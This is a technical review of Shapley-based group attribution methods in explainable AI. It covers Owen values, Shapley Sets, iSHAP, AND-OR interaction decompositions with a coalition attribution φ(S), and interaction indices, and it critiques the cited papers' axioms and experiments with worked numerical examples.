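For images, the blocks usually form a tree. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for trees in which every region splits into two halves. To score a pixel in one half, the method averages the results with the other half visible and with it masked, and repeats this step inside the pixel's own half. Where the splitting stops, it divides the region's effect equally among its pixels. Going down d levels takes on the order of 4^d runs of the model, so practical software splits only the regions with the highest totals until it reaches a fixed number of runs. The Partition Explainer in SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley explanations, works this way and cuts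 the image into rectangles.

Rashid and colleagues call the results Shapley values. That can mislead, because the shape of the tree changes the values even when the calculation is exact. Suppose a model needs all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs", so that each token has a Shapley value of 1/5. If the tree joins the tokens from left to right, with "dogs" last, then "dogs" gets 1/2, "and" gets 1/4, "cats" gets 1/8, and "rain" and "-ing" get 1/16 each. A tree that joins them from right to left gives "rain" 1/2 and "dogs" 1/16.

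Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, defend Owen values for images on different grounds. They argue that the null condition is wrong for pixels, because a pixel may add nothing while its neighbours are visible, even though the region matters. But the null condition applies only to pixels that add nothing to any coalition, including those without their neighbours. If every pixel in a region were null, revealing them one at a time would never change the output, so the region as a whole would have no effect.

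Zhou and colleagues replace the null condition with a group version, which gives every member of a block 0 if the block as a whole never changes the output. They state that this axiom, together with efficiency, linearity and symmetry within groups, leads to the Owen value. The Owen value violates this axiom, so Owen's original axioms are the better justification. In the earlier game that is worth 1 only when 1 and 3 are visible and 2 is masked, the block {1, 2} never changes the output. With {3} as the other block, though, the Owen values of 1 and 2 are 1/4 and −1/4, which sum to 0 but are not each 0 as the axiom requires.

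### Unequal weights

The Owen value counts a block as one player, however large it is. We could instead let a merged unit keep the combined weight of its members. The weighted Shapley value, which Shapley also introduced, divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights rather than equally. If every variable has weight 1 and a merged unit's weight is its size, [ab] has weight 2 and c has weight 1:

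| Game | Values of a and b, added | [ab] with weight 1 | [ab] with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_abc | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| u_ac | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Running example | 12 | 11 | 12⅓ |

The weights remove the gap in u_abc but create one in u_ac, because b adds to its unit's weight even though it has no effect there. In the running example, I(abc) no longer causes a gap, but I(ac) = 2 causes one of 1/3. The error can be much larger when a unit contains many variables that have no effect. If one useful pixel is merged with nine that the model ignores, the merged unit gets 10/11 of an interaction with one outside pixel, whereas the useful pixel alone would get 1/2.

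Other positive weights don't solve the problem. In u_ac, variable a gets w_a/(w_a + w_c) before the merger, and [ab] gets (w_a + w_b)/(w_a + w_b + w_c) afterwards. These shares differ whenever all the weights are positive.

Size weights are correct when each block is a partnership, meaning that no member contributes until all are present. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite a result by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet that the members' Shapley values then add up to the block's weighted Shapley value, with its size as the weight. This explains why the partnership of a and b also had a joint value of 12⅓. A tokenizer that always hides a whole word when any part of it is missing would meet this condition, but masking tokens individually does not.

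Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga compare two ways to divide a block's weighted value among its members. Both apply the Shapley value inside the block, as Owen did, and they differ in the weight of an incomplete block. In a version by Anat Levy and Richard McLean, the block keeps its full weight when some members are absent. In one by Vidal-Puga, the weight falls with the number of members present, and this version avoids Harsanyi's paradox. For u_ac with the blocks {a, b} and {c}, the results are:

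| Weight of an incomplete block | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size of the block | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Number of members present | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

The first version gives a twice as much as c, even though they contribute equally. The second also gives credit to b, which has no effect on the output, so it violates the null condition as well as full symmetry. Besner (2018), in *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value and the Harsanyi set*, takes a more general approach by letting the weights depend on the game. Besner characterises the resulting rule with a condition on splitting one player into several.

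### Fixed orders and asymmetric Shapley values

If c has a far larger weight than b, and b has a far larger weight than a, almost all of each group's dividend goes to the member with the largest weight. In the limit, a gets 2, b gets 1 + 4 = 5, and c gets 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. These are the amounts that the variables add when they enter in the order a, b, c, so the rule violates only symmetry among the four axioms.

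Neighbours in this order can merge without changing their total, as with tokens read from left to right. But a and c are not neighbours, and merging them does change their total. Separately they get 13 in all, while the merged unit [ac] adds 7 if it comes before b and 17 if it comes after.

Asymmetric Shapley values are a compromise between using one fixed order and averaging over all orders. Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed them in 2020 for inputs with known causal relations. If a causes b, for example, the average may include only the orders in which a comes before b. Sivill and Flach (2023) explain in *Shapley Sets* that the aim is to give all the credit to a variable that fully determines another. Suppose a model reads only b, b is always a copy of a, and the masking method fills in missing values from the visible ones, so that either variable reveals the other. The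 Shapley value then gives each of them half of the output, while the asymmetric value gives all of it to a.

The effect depends on the masking method. The outputs in the running example contain no such copying, and requiring a to come before b lowers a from 7 to 2⅔ and raises b from 5 to 9, because b now completes their interactions and receives the dividends. Together they get 11⅔, which still differs from the merged-unit value. If we also require a and b to be adjacent, only the orders a, b, c and c, a, b remain. Then a gets 3 and b gets 8, which add up to 11, the value of [ab].

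So keeping the group's members together, rather than causal order, makes group values consistent. The approach also requires the analyst to know the causal structure, which Sivill and Flach note has limited its use.

### Choosing groups with few outside interactions

If we divide the input into blocks that do not interact with one another, the value of each block treated as a single unit equals the sum of its members' values, and all the Shapley axioms can hold. Each block S then has the value v(S) − v(∅), with no weights to choose. However, the analyst can no longer choose groups freely.

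Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, looks for the smallest blocks of this kind. It starts with one variable and tests whether it interacts with all the others taken together. In the running example, revealing everything raises the output by 18, but a alone contributes 2 and {b, c} contributes 4, so the remaining 12 units come from interaction. The method then repeatedly halves the set of other variables, testing each half, until it reaches single variables. Variable a interacts with b by 4 units and with c by 2, so all three belong in the same block. The search takes on the order of n log n steps.

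For the running example, the method returns a single block worth 18, which is correct but uninformative. Sivill and Flach acknowledge this limitation for functions such as x₁x₂x₃, where every variable interacts with every other. If I(ac) and I(abc) were both 0, the method would return the more useful answer of 7 for {a, b} and 3 for {c}.

Halving could miss an effect that requires all three variables, since neither half would show an interaction with a. Sivill and Flach therefore run the tests with randomly chosen inputs and replacement values. For x₁x₂x₃, replacing a missing variable with 0 hides the interactions between pairs, but most other replacements reveal them. Because the inputs are random, the blocks describe the model's behaviour across inputs, and two variables may share a block even if they do not interact on the input being explained.

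In the first test, on three formulas with seven variables each, Shapley Sets had an average error of 0, while the Shapley value had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. The test favours Shapley Sets by design, because it treats the total for a variable's block as that variable's correct score. For 2x₁x₂ with both variables equal to 1, the test's correct score for each variable is 2, so it counts the Shapley value's scores of 1 and 1 as errors.

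A second test used a linear formula with correlated inputs. When the masking method filled in missing values from the visible ones, Shapley Sets had an error of 0.204 for a linear model, compared with 0.211 for Shapley values, and 0.071 for a tree-based model, compared with 0.073. These differences are small relative to the variation between samples. With a copy of one input added, Shapley Sets had an error of 0.074, compared with 0.150 for Shapley values. This advantage is more convincing, because a redundant copy should not change the other variables' attributions.

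On real data, Sivill and Flach removed the variable or block with the highest score and measured how far the prediction remained from its baseline, so lower numbers are better:

| Dataset | Shapley Sets, missing values from averages | Shapley Sets, missing values from visible inputs | Kernel SHAP | Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Diabetes | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
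| Correlation | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.072 |

Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP are standard ways to approximate Shapley values. Sivill and Flach state that Shapley Sets scored best on all three datasets, but the 0.010 they report for Tree SHAP on the diabetes data contradicts this. Shapley Sets may also mask several variables when it removes a block, while the other methods mask only one. Sivill and Flach argue that masking more variables does not guarantee a better score. They also report that, when missing values were filled in from the visible inputs, the blocks varied widely with the threshold for counting an interaction.

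Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, allow some interaction between blocks in exchange for smaller blocks. Their method, iSHAP, chooses the partition that minimises

( v(N) − Σ v(S) )² + λ · (number of pairs of variables that share a block)

with v(∅) set to 0 and the sum taken over all blocks S. The difference in brackets is the sum of all dividends that cross block boundaries, and λ sets the penalty for large blocks. For the running example, the choices are:

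| Blocks | Crossing dividends, added | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 12 | 144 |
| {a, b}, {c} | 8 | 64 + λ |
| {a, c}, {b} | 10 | 100 + λ |
| {b, c}, {a} | 12 | 144 + λ |
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 3λ |

The method keeps all three variables in one block if λ is below 32, splits them into {a, b} and {c} if λ is between 32 and 80, and separates all three if λ is above 80. It then gives each block its merged-unit value, which is 11 for {a, b} and 7 for {c}. These scores always add up to the output, but because 8 units still cross the boundary between the blocks, the 11 differs from the total of 12 that a and b get when scored separately. Crossing dividends of opposite sign can also cancel in the objective, so a small error does not prove that the blocks are independent.

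The number of partitions grows too quickly to try them all, so iSHAP first tests each pair of variables for an average interaction across random sets of visible variables. It considers only blocks whose members are linked by chains of interacting pairs. But in the model that needs any two of three words, each pair's interaction averages 0 if the third word is visible half the time, so iSHAP keeps the words apart even though none has any effect alone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may wrongly separate variables in such cases.

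Experiments with iSHAP suggest that the compromise often works. Each test mixed the features of two data points at random, added up the contributions the explanation assigned to those features, and compared the sum with the model's actual output. On a credit dataset, iSHAP had an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction. SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and NSHAP (which scores every set of variables) had values of 0.6 to 0.7. NSHAP could handle at most 16 features. The exact version of iSHAP handled up to 32 within an hour, and a faster version, which merges blocks greedily, handled hundreds.

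Xu and colleagues also explain a prediction that a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient would survive. SHAP gave the patient's hypertension a positive contribution of 7.1 percentage points to predicted survival, although hypertension is a known risk factor. iSHAP put hypertension, diabetes and age in one block with a strong positive interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model associates the two conditions with less danger in a patient younger than most others in the data.

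### Groups based on the content of an image

Two image methods from 2026 also adapt the groups to the input, but neither looks for blocks that do not interact. Rashid and colleagues build their tree by repeatedly merging adjacent regions, with a preference for similar colours, small areas and short outlines. They report that this locates objects with fewer model runs than using rectangles, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred the results. However, colour is only indirect evidence about the model. For example, a classifier may need both a dog's dark nose and its pale ears, which this tree is likely to merge late.

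O-Shap, the method of Zhou and colleagues, finds edges in the image and then merges neighbouring regions that produce similar outputs when shown alone. It aims to build a tree in which any region that contains a recognisable dog's face is itself recognisable as a dog. Their proof that the method achieves this assumes that a merged region's output is roughly the average of its parts' outputs. This need not be true when the parts interact, and comparing their separate outputs does not show whether they do. For example, two regions that each have no effect by themselves produce the same output when shown separately, whether or not they have an effect together.

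On images with known object outlines, O-Shap's highlighted areas overlapped the objects better than plain SHAP's (0.3375 against 0.2780). SHAP matched the rectangular boxes around the objects better (0.6149 against 0.4707). Both tests measure how closely an explanation matches the object's location, so an explanation would lose points for correctly showing that the model relied on the background.

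## Coalition attribution from AND-OR interactions and its efficiency equation

Most of the methods above are designed to make a group's value agree with the values of its members. Zheng and colleagues accept that the two differ, and define a value φ(S) for any group S the analyst picks. They then explain the difference between φ(S) and the sum of the members' Shapley values. In the running example, the Shapley values of a and b add up to 12, while φ({a, b}) can be 8, 10, 1 or −6, depending on how the analyst describes the interactions in the model.

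### OR interactions

Dividends are an awkward way to describe variables that can replace each other. Take the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing", and suppose either adjective alone lowers a model's output by 1 and adding the other changes nothing. The dividends are −1 for "boring", −1 for "disappointing" and +1 for the pair. The +1 only corrects the double counting, but it looks as if the two words together made the review more favourable.

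Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add a second kind of interaction for such cases. An OR interaction among the variables in T has its effect as soon as at least one of them is visible. If the whole output consists of OR interactions, their sizes are

I_or(T) = −Σ_{L ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T| − |L|} v(N∖L)

For a single variable, the OR interaction is the drop in output when that variable alone is masked. AND interactions therefore start from the fully masked input and reveal variables, while OR interactions start from the complete input and mask them. In the movie sentence, the pair has an OR interaction of −1 and the single words have none, which is a much simpler description.

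The running example has these interactions:

| T | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| OR only | 14 | 11 | 11 | −10 | −8 | −6 | 6 |

Both rows add up to 18 and reproduce all eight outputs. For instance, when only a is visible, the OR interactions that contain a add up to 14 − 10 − 8 + 6 = 2. Li and Zhang prove that only one list of AND effects and only one list of OR effects reproduce every output. In this example, the OR effects are large positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel, because the variables reinforce one another.

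### Dividing the output between the two kinds

Li and Zhang expect a network to contain both kinds of interaction, so they divide its output into two parts:

v_and(S) = ½ v(S) + γ_S  and  v_or(S) = ½ v(S) − γ_S

They compute the AND interactions from the first part and the OR interactions from the second. The two together reproduce the output on every masked input:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{∅ ≠ T ⊆ S} I_and(T) + Σ_{T ∩ S ≠ ∅} I_or(T)

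There is one free number γ_S for each of the 2^n masked inputs, and the equation holds whatever these numbers are. Matching the model's output therefore cannot tell us which split to use. Li and Zhang choose the split that minimises the total size of all the effects,

Σ_T ( |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)| )

This is the idea behind Lasso, a standard statistical method that pushes small coefficients to zero. The search starts from the even split, where every γ_S is 0. Li and Zhang also allow a small error in each output, for example 5% of v(N) − v(∅), if that shortens the list of effects.

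*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same objective and treats effects below a chosen threshold as noise. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the decomposition to language models.

With two variables, we can solve the minimisation by hand. Suppose the dividends of a, b and ab are x, y and z. If we give the pair an OR interaction of size β, the AND interactions become x − β, y − β and z + β, so the total size is

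|β| + |x − β| + |y − β| + |z + β|

Any β from the second to the third smallest of the four numbers 0, x, y and −z minimises it. In the movie sentence, the numbers are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so β must be −1 and all the AND interactions disappear. In models where the second and third numbers differ, the best split is not unique.

### The coalition attribution

The Shapley value divides an OR interaction equally among its members, just as it divides an AND interaction. If the variables arrive in random order, the last member of T to arrive triggers an AND effect and the first triggers an OR effect. Every member is equally likely to be first or last. Zheng and colleagues therefore write the Shapley value as

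φ(i) = Σ_{T ∋ i} (1/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

The split makes no difference here. For a, the OR row gives 14 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 7, the same Shapley value as before.

They then extend the formula to a group by keeping only the interactions that contain all of it:

φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S|/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

If the model has a pattern that needs all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs", then "raining", which is two of those tokens, gets 2/5 of the pattern's effect. Patterns that involve "rain" but not "-ing", including "rain" by itself, add nothing to the group's value. For {a, b} in the running example, with AND interactions only, the formula gives 4 + (2/3) · 6 = 8. For a single variable, it gives the Shapley value.

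When a model has only AND interactions, φ(S) equals the chaining interaction index of Marichal and Roubens, which also gives I(T) the weight |S|/|T|. In *Union Shapley Value*, Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) describe this quantity as the Intersection Shapley value multiplied by the size of the group. They call it the dual of the sum of the members' Shapley values, because the two use the same weights and differ only in whether a set must contain the whole group. Dividing φ(S) by |S| therefore gives the Intersection Shapley value, the dual of the Union Shapley value. For {a, b}, the result is 4.

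The match no longer holds once OR interactions are included. The two interchangeable words from earlier, either of which raises the output by 1, have an Intersection Shapley value of −1/2. The sparsest split describes the pair with one OR interaction of 1, so φ(S)/|S| is +1/2. The positive number is a more sensible measure of contribution.

Zheng and colleagues contrast their value φ(S) with interaction scores, which they say keep each set's effect separate instead of summarising overlapping effects in one number. This is true of dividends, but the Shapley interaction index and the chaining index, like φ(S), combine the effects of all sets that contain the group.

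Counting only interactions that contain the whole group can give a large group a score of 0 even when it affects the output. Ren and colleagues measured the AND interactions in three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) and found that those among many variables were usually close to zero. They regard an interaction that needs 100 variables as a sign of overfitting. If a model has no interactions among more than, say, ten variables, φ(S) under the AND reading is 0 for every group of eleven or more. An image region of 100 pixels would then get 0 even if masking it changed the classification.

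### The axioms and the missing uniqueness result

Zheng and colleagues state five axioms for φ(S). Four are familiar: anonymity, additivity, Tsai and colleagues' condition about exchanging two variables, and the dummy axiom in its interaction reading, which gives 0 to a group with a null member. The fifth concerns whole coalitions. If every part of A has the same effect as every equally large part of B, then A and B must have the same value, and their values must remain equal when the same outside variables are added to both.

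This axiom is weaker than the coalition exchange condition that several other group values violate, because it also compares the parts of the two coalitions. In the running example, it therefore does not apply to {a, b} and {a, c}, which have the values 8 and 6 under the AND reading.

The list reduces to anonymity, additivity and the dummy axiom. Applied to parts with one member each, the condition on coalitions makes every variable in A interchangeable with every variable in B. We can then turn A into B by exchanging one variable at a time. The condition of Tsai and colleagues, which follows from anonymity, keeps the value the same at each step.

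These three axioms do not determine the weight |S|/|T|, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that they do. If linearity replaces additivity, they are the conditions of the representation theorem, and many indices satisfy them. Kępczyński and Skibski also require that no group has a negative value when all dividends are non-negative, but this only rules out negative weights. The Shapley interaction index and the Intersection Shapley value still satisfy all these conditions. Both also agree with the Shapley value on single variables, so requiring this agreement as well would not single out φ(S).

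For AND interactions, Fujimoto and colleagues' condition that leads to the chaining index would determine the weights. No comparable result covers φ(S) when the split between AND and OR interactions is fitted.

### Deriving the efficiency equation

Because the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, we can divide the change in output between the variables in S and the rest:

v(N) − v(∅) = Σ_{i ∈ S} φ(i) + Σ_{i ∉ S} φ(i)

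The variables in S together receive a fraction |T ∩ S|/|T| of each interaction T. If T contains all of S, this fraction is |S|/|T|, and the sum over all such T is φ(S). The other interactions that involve S cover only part of it. Zheng and colleagues therefore obtain

v(N) − v(∅) = φ(S) + Σ_{i ∉ S} φ(i) + Σ_{T ∩ S ≠ ∅, T ⊉ S} (|T ∩ S|/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

For {a, b} under the AND reading, the last sum consists of I(a) = 2, I(b) = 1, half of I(ac) = 2 and half of I(bc) = 0:

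18 = 8 + 6 + 4

Zheng and colleagues call the equation a type of efficiency. It is an identity with a remainder, and it does not give block efficiency, because φ({a, b}) and φ({c}) add up to 14 rather than the full output of 18. The gap is largest for the whole input, because φ(N) counts only the interaction among all the variables. That makes φ(N) = I(N) = 6, and the other 12 units of output are in the equation's last sum.

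Other group values satisfy an equation of this kind too. With the merged-unit value of {a, b}, for example, we could write 18 = 11 + 6 + 1 and call the 1 a remainder. The equation alone is therefore no reason to prefer φ(S), but for φ(S) we can interpret the remainder as the credit that a and b earn from patterns that do not use both.

The same calculation works for each member. Variable a gets 4 as its half of φ({a, b}), 2 from its own effect and 1 from its interaction with c, for a total of 7. Variable b gets 4 + 1 + 0 = 5.

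### Two different conflicts

Zheng and colleagues define a conflict as the difference between two calculations, one using single variables as inputs and the other using groups. In the second calculation, the value of "raining" is its merged-unit value. But their theorems compare the sum of the members' values with φ(S), which is computed from the interactions among the original tokens and doesn't involve a second calculation.

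The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. The table uses the sparsest split for the unanimity games, which has only AND interactions. It uses the AND reading for the running example.

| Game | Sum for a and b | φ({a, b}) | Merged-unit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_abc | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| u_ac | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u_a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running example | 12 | 8 | 11 |

In u_abc, φ({a, b}) equals the sum of the individual values of a and b, but merging a and b changes their total from 2/3 to 1/2. In u_ac, merging them leaves their total unchanged, but φ({a, b}) differs from the sum of their individual values by 1/2. A corollary by Zheng and colleagues states that there is no conflict if no interaction covers only part of S. This is correct when φ(S) is compared with the sum of its members' values, but u_abc shows that it fails for the conflict they originally defined.

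For a pair, no single interaction causes both gaps. Merging matters when an interaction contains both members and at least one outsider, whereas φ(S) falls short of the sum when an interaction contains exactly one member. In larger groups, some interactions cause both gaps, such as one that contains two of three members and an outsider.

So φ(S) measures only how much of the members' credit comes from patterns that contain the whole group. It does not explain why an attribution over words disagrees with one over tokens.

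### How the value depends on the split

The sum of members and the merged-unit value are the same for every split, because the model's outputs determine them directly. φ(S) has no such protection. Four possible splits of the running example give these results:

| Split | Total size of effects | φ({a, b}) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| AND, with an OR interaction of 1 for {a, b} | 18 | 10 | 2 |
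| Even split | 42 | 1 | 11 |
| OR only | 66 | −6 | 18 |

In every row, φ({a, b}), the remainder and c's value of 6 add up to 18, so the efficiency equation cannot be used to choose among the rows.

Minimising the total size rules out the last two rows but not the first two. The effects must add up to 18, so their total size is at least 18, and any split without negative effects reaches this minimum. Such splits can give {a, b} any value from 8 to 10. Counting the non-zero effects doesn't separate the first two rows either, since both have six. In the second row they are 1 for a, 3 for c, 5 for ab, 2 for ac and 6 for abc, plus the OR interaction of 1.

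In an even simpler model, the ambiguity covers the whole output. Suppose each of two variables adds 1 to the output, whether or not the other is visible. One description has two separate effects of 1. Another has an OR interaction of 1 between the variables, triggered by the first to appear, and an AND interaction of 1, triggered by the second. Both descriptions reproduce every output with two non-zero effects and a total size of 2, but the first gives the pair a value of 0 and the second gives it the whole output, 2. The even split already has the minimal size here and also gives 0, so a search that starts there would return 0, but only because of where it started.

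The proofs of the axioms also depend on how v is split into v_and and v_or. To prove additivity, Zheng and colleagues assume without proof that the AND part of v₁ + v₂ is the sum of the AND parts of v₁ and v₂. The proofs of the other axioms likewise assume that v_and and v_or inherit the relevant property of v. A fixed split, such as AND only or half and half, meets these assumptions, but the sparsest split is not guaranteed to.

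The model in which either of two words is enough is a counterexample to additivity. Its output is the sum of three games, u_a, u_b and −u_ab. Each has a unique sparsest split, and their values of φ({a, b}) are 0, 0 and −1, which add up to −1. The unique sparsest split of the summed game is a single OR interaction of 1, so its φ({a, b}) is +1. No rule for choosing among equally good splits can restore additivity, because the choice doesn't change φ in any of the four games.

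Symmetry fails less severely. If three variables each add 1 to the output, the fit may describe a and b with an AND and an OR interaction and leave c separate. Then {a, b} gets 2 and {a, c} gets 0, although b and c affect the output equally. Averaging this split with the one with b and c swapped removes the difference without increasing the total size.

Including OR interactions gives redundant words a sensible value, but φ(S) is then no longer additive, and in some models the size of φ(S) depends on details of the fitting procedure. An analyst can keep all five axioms by using only AND interactions, but groups of words that merely repeat one another then get negative values.

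### Scores for a group's faithfulness

Zheng and colleagues call a group faithful if the model mostly uses its members together, and they propose three scores for this. The first compares the two parts of a member's Shapley value, its equal share of φ(S) and whatever is left:

R(i) = |φ(S)/|S|| / ( |φ(S)/|S|| + |φ(i) − φ(S)/|S|| )

Positive and negative interactions can cancel in R. The other two scores prevent this by adding up the sizes of the effects, J(T) = |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|:

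R′(i) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} J(T)/|T|  ÷  Σ_{T ∋ i} J(T)/|T|

Q(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S|/|T|) · J(T)  ÷  Σ_{T ∩ S ≠ ∅} (|T ∩ S|/|T|) · J(T)

R′ measures the share of one member's activity that involves the whole group, and Q measures the same share for all the members together. All three scores lie between 0 and 1. In the running example with AND interactions only, R is 4/7 ≈ 0.57 for a and 4/5 = 0.80 for b. R′ has the same values because no effect is negative, and Q is 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

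These scores also depend on which split is chosen. For the four splits in the table above, Q({a, b}) is 0.67, 0.83, 0.38 and 0.30. In the model where two variables each add 1, the two equally sparse descriptions give Q = 0 and Q = 1, so the same pair counts as entirely unfaithful or entirely faithful. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary among equally good splits of a trained network.

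An important group can also have a low score. A pair of words with strong separate effects and no interaction has Q = 0 if the fit records the effects separately, even if the pair accounts for the whole output.

### Tests of the equations and of the scores

Zheng and colleagues first check their equations on trained networks. They compute a variable's Shapley value twice, once directly and once from φ(S) and the remaining interactions. The average difference was 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ for groups of one variable and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ for groups of five. When they reconstructed the model's output from the efficiency equation, the error for groups of one was 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. They take the small differences in the first test as proof that the theory is correct.

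However, both equations are algebraic identities, so they would hold for any split, even with an untrained network or a table of random outputs. Errors near 10⁻⁷ are about what rounding in 32-bit arithmetic produces. They show that the code is right, but not whether φ(S) is a good value for a group.

The test on toy functions is more informative, because the correct interactions are known. Zheng and colleagues trained networks to reproduce 20 functions of the form

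f(x) = Σ_k w_k · Π_{j ∈ T_k} x_j

in which every input is 0 or 1. Each product is an AND interaction among the variables in T_k. They then scored three types of group. A purely faithful group lies inside at least one T_k, and no T_k contains only part of it. For a purely unfaithful group, some T_k contain part of it and none contains all of it. A partially faithful group has interactions of both types.

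| Type of group | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partially faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Purely unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Perfect scores would be 1 for the first type and 0 for the last, so the networks learned the functions well and the fit recovered most of their structure. But the functions contain only AND interactions with separate weights, and the test doesn't cover OR interactions. The test also defines a faithful group by the same condition that the scores measure, so it can't show whether a group's value should include its members' separate effects.

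For text, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT-large and LLaMA on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled by sentiment. They selected ten words from each sentence by hand as input variables. In a sentence about "the mesmerizing performances of the leads", they chose "mesmerizing performances" as a natural group. In another sentence, they chose "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "blair witch".

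| Group and model | Q | R of the two words | R′ of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mesmerizing performances", BERT-large | 0.743 | 0.690, 0.677 | 0.682, 0.685 |
| "mesmerizing performances", LLaMA | 0.746 | 0.611, 0.726 | 0.652, 0.739 |
| "rivaling blair", BERT-large | 0.425 | 0.145, 0.250 | 0.391, 0.466 |

The natural phrase scores higher, as expected, and the two models give it nearly the same Q. But two sentences are little evidence, and the scores have no agreed cut-off. Zheng and colleagues classify "rivaling blair" as unfaithful, although its score of 0.425 is closer to the toy test's average for partially faithful groups (0.590) than to the average for unfaithful ones (0.013).

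The image test used the networks VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Zheng and colleagues divided each image into 8 × 8 regions and picked ten by hand, including neighbouring regions with a recognisable meaning and others chosen at random. Regions that together showed a horse's head got high scores, while randomly chosen groups got low ones. Neighbouring regions differ from random ones in more than meaning, so comparing the meaningful groups with neighbouring regions that show no single object would have been a harder test.

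Zheng and colleagues write on the paper's conference page that their results "aligned better with human intuition". Their experiments do not compare φ(S) or the three scores with another group value or interaction index, so they cannot show that a different rule would do worse.

### The limit of ten variables

All the tests on real data use ten variables because the method requires the model's output on every masked version of the input, which with ten already means 1,024 runs. It also requires fitting 1,024 numbers γ_S.

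Leaving variables out of the analysis changes the values of the others. In the running example, if the analyst keeps c always visible and studies only a and b, their AND interaction is 18 − 7 − 4 + 3 = 10, so φ({a, b}) rises from 8 to 10. The interaction among a, b and c now counts in full as an interaction between a and b, because c is part of the background.

This matters most in the application to Go. Zheng and colleagues analysed KataGo, a strong open-source program, after it had played 40 moves against itself. Professional players selected five white and five black stones as the variables, and all other stones stayed on the board. Masking a stone meant removing it. The output v(S) was the log-odds of the program's score for White, corrected for how many more white than black stones remained among the ten. A positive φ(S) therefore means that the shape helps White.

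Zheng and colleagues chose some shapes from classical patterns marked by professional players and others from the sets with the strongest interactions in the analysis. The second method favours shapes with high φ(S), because φ(S) includes the full interaction among exactly the members of S. Five expert players then compared the shapes with their understanding of the game. On the players' advice, they left out shapes of more than six stones, which often had a negligible effect. That fits the expectation that φ(S) shrinks as groups grow.

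Some of the shapes did not match the experts' intuition, though the experts reported learning something from them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by looking a few moves ahead, while the network has learned long-term regularities from many more games. This explanation may be right, but an unsuitable split or the choice of ten stones could also produce an unfamiliar shape. Agreement with human judgement counted as support for the method in the tests on sentences and images, so disagreement in Go cannot also count as support without further evidence. One could test the shapes by changing one stone at a time on new boards and checking whether the program's evaluation changes as φ(S) predicts.

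## Interaction indices that add up to the model output

The Shapley interaction index gives the sets in the running example scores that add up to 39, although the output is only 18. Interaction efficiency rules out such totals. The analyst chooses a maximum set size k and scores every non-empty set of up to k variables, and the scores must satisfy

Σ_{S ≠ ∅, |S| ≤ k} score of S = v(N) − v(∅)

For k = 1, this is the ordinary efficiency axiom. If k equals the number of variables, the dividends already meet the requirement. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) lists further conditions that the dividends satisfy. Two of these, recursion and interaction distribution, are hard to satisfy together when set size is limited. Analysts need a limit because the full list is too long to read. With 20 variables, there are only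 210 sets of one or two.

With k = 2, the running example has six scores. The dividends of those six sets add up to 12, so the remaining I(abc) = 6 has to go somewhere:

| Method | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends, leaving out I(abc) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
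| Aggregated Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Joint Shapley value | 86/18 | 64/18 | 72/18 | 36/18 | 38/18 | 28/18 | 18 |

The Shapley-Taylor index adds 2 to each pair. Faith-Shap and the aggregated index add 3 to each pair and subtract 1 from each variable. The joint Shapley value redistributes all the dividends, not only I(abc).

In the second, third and fourth rows, a variable's own score plus half of its pair scores gives back its Shapley value. For a, this is 2 + (6 + 4)/2 = 7 or 1 + (7 + 5)/2 = 7. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove this for all three methods. It follows from axioms that the three share. In the unanimity game on t variables, let each variable score x and each pair y. Interaction efficiency requires

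t·x + (t(t − 1)/2)·y = 1

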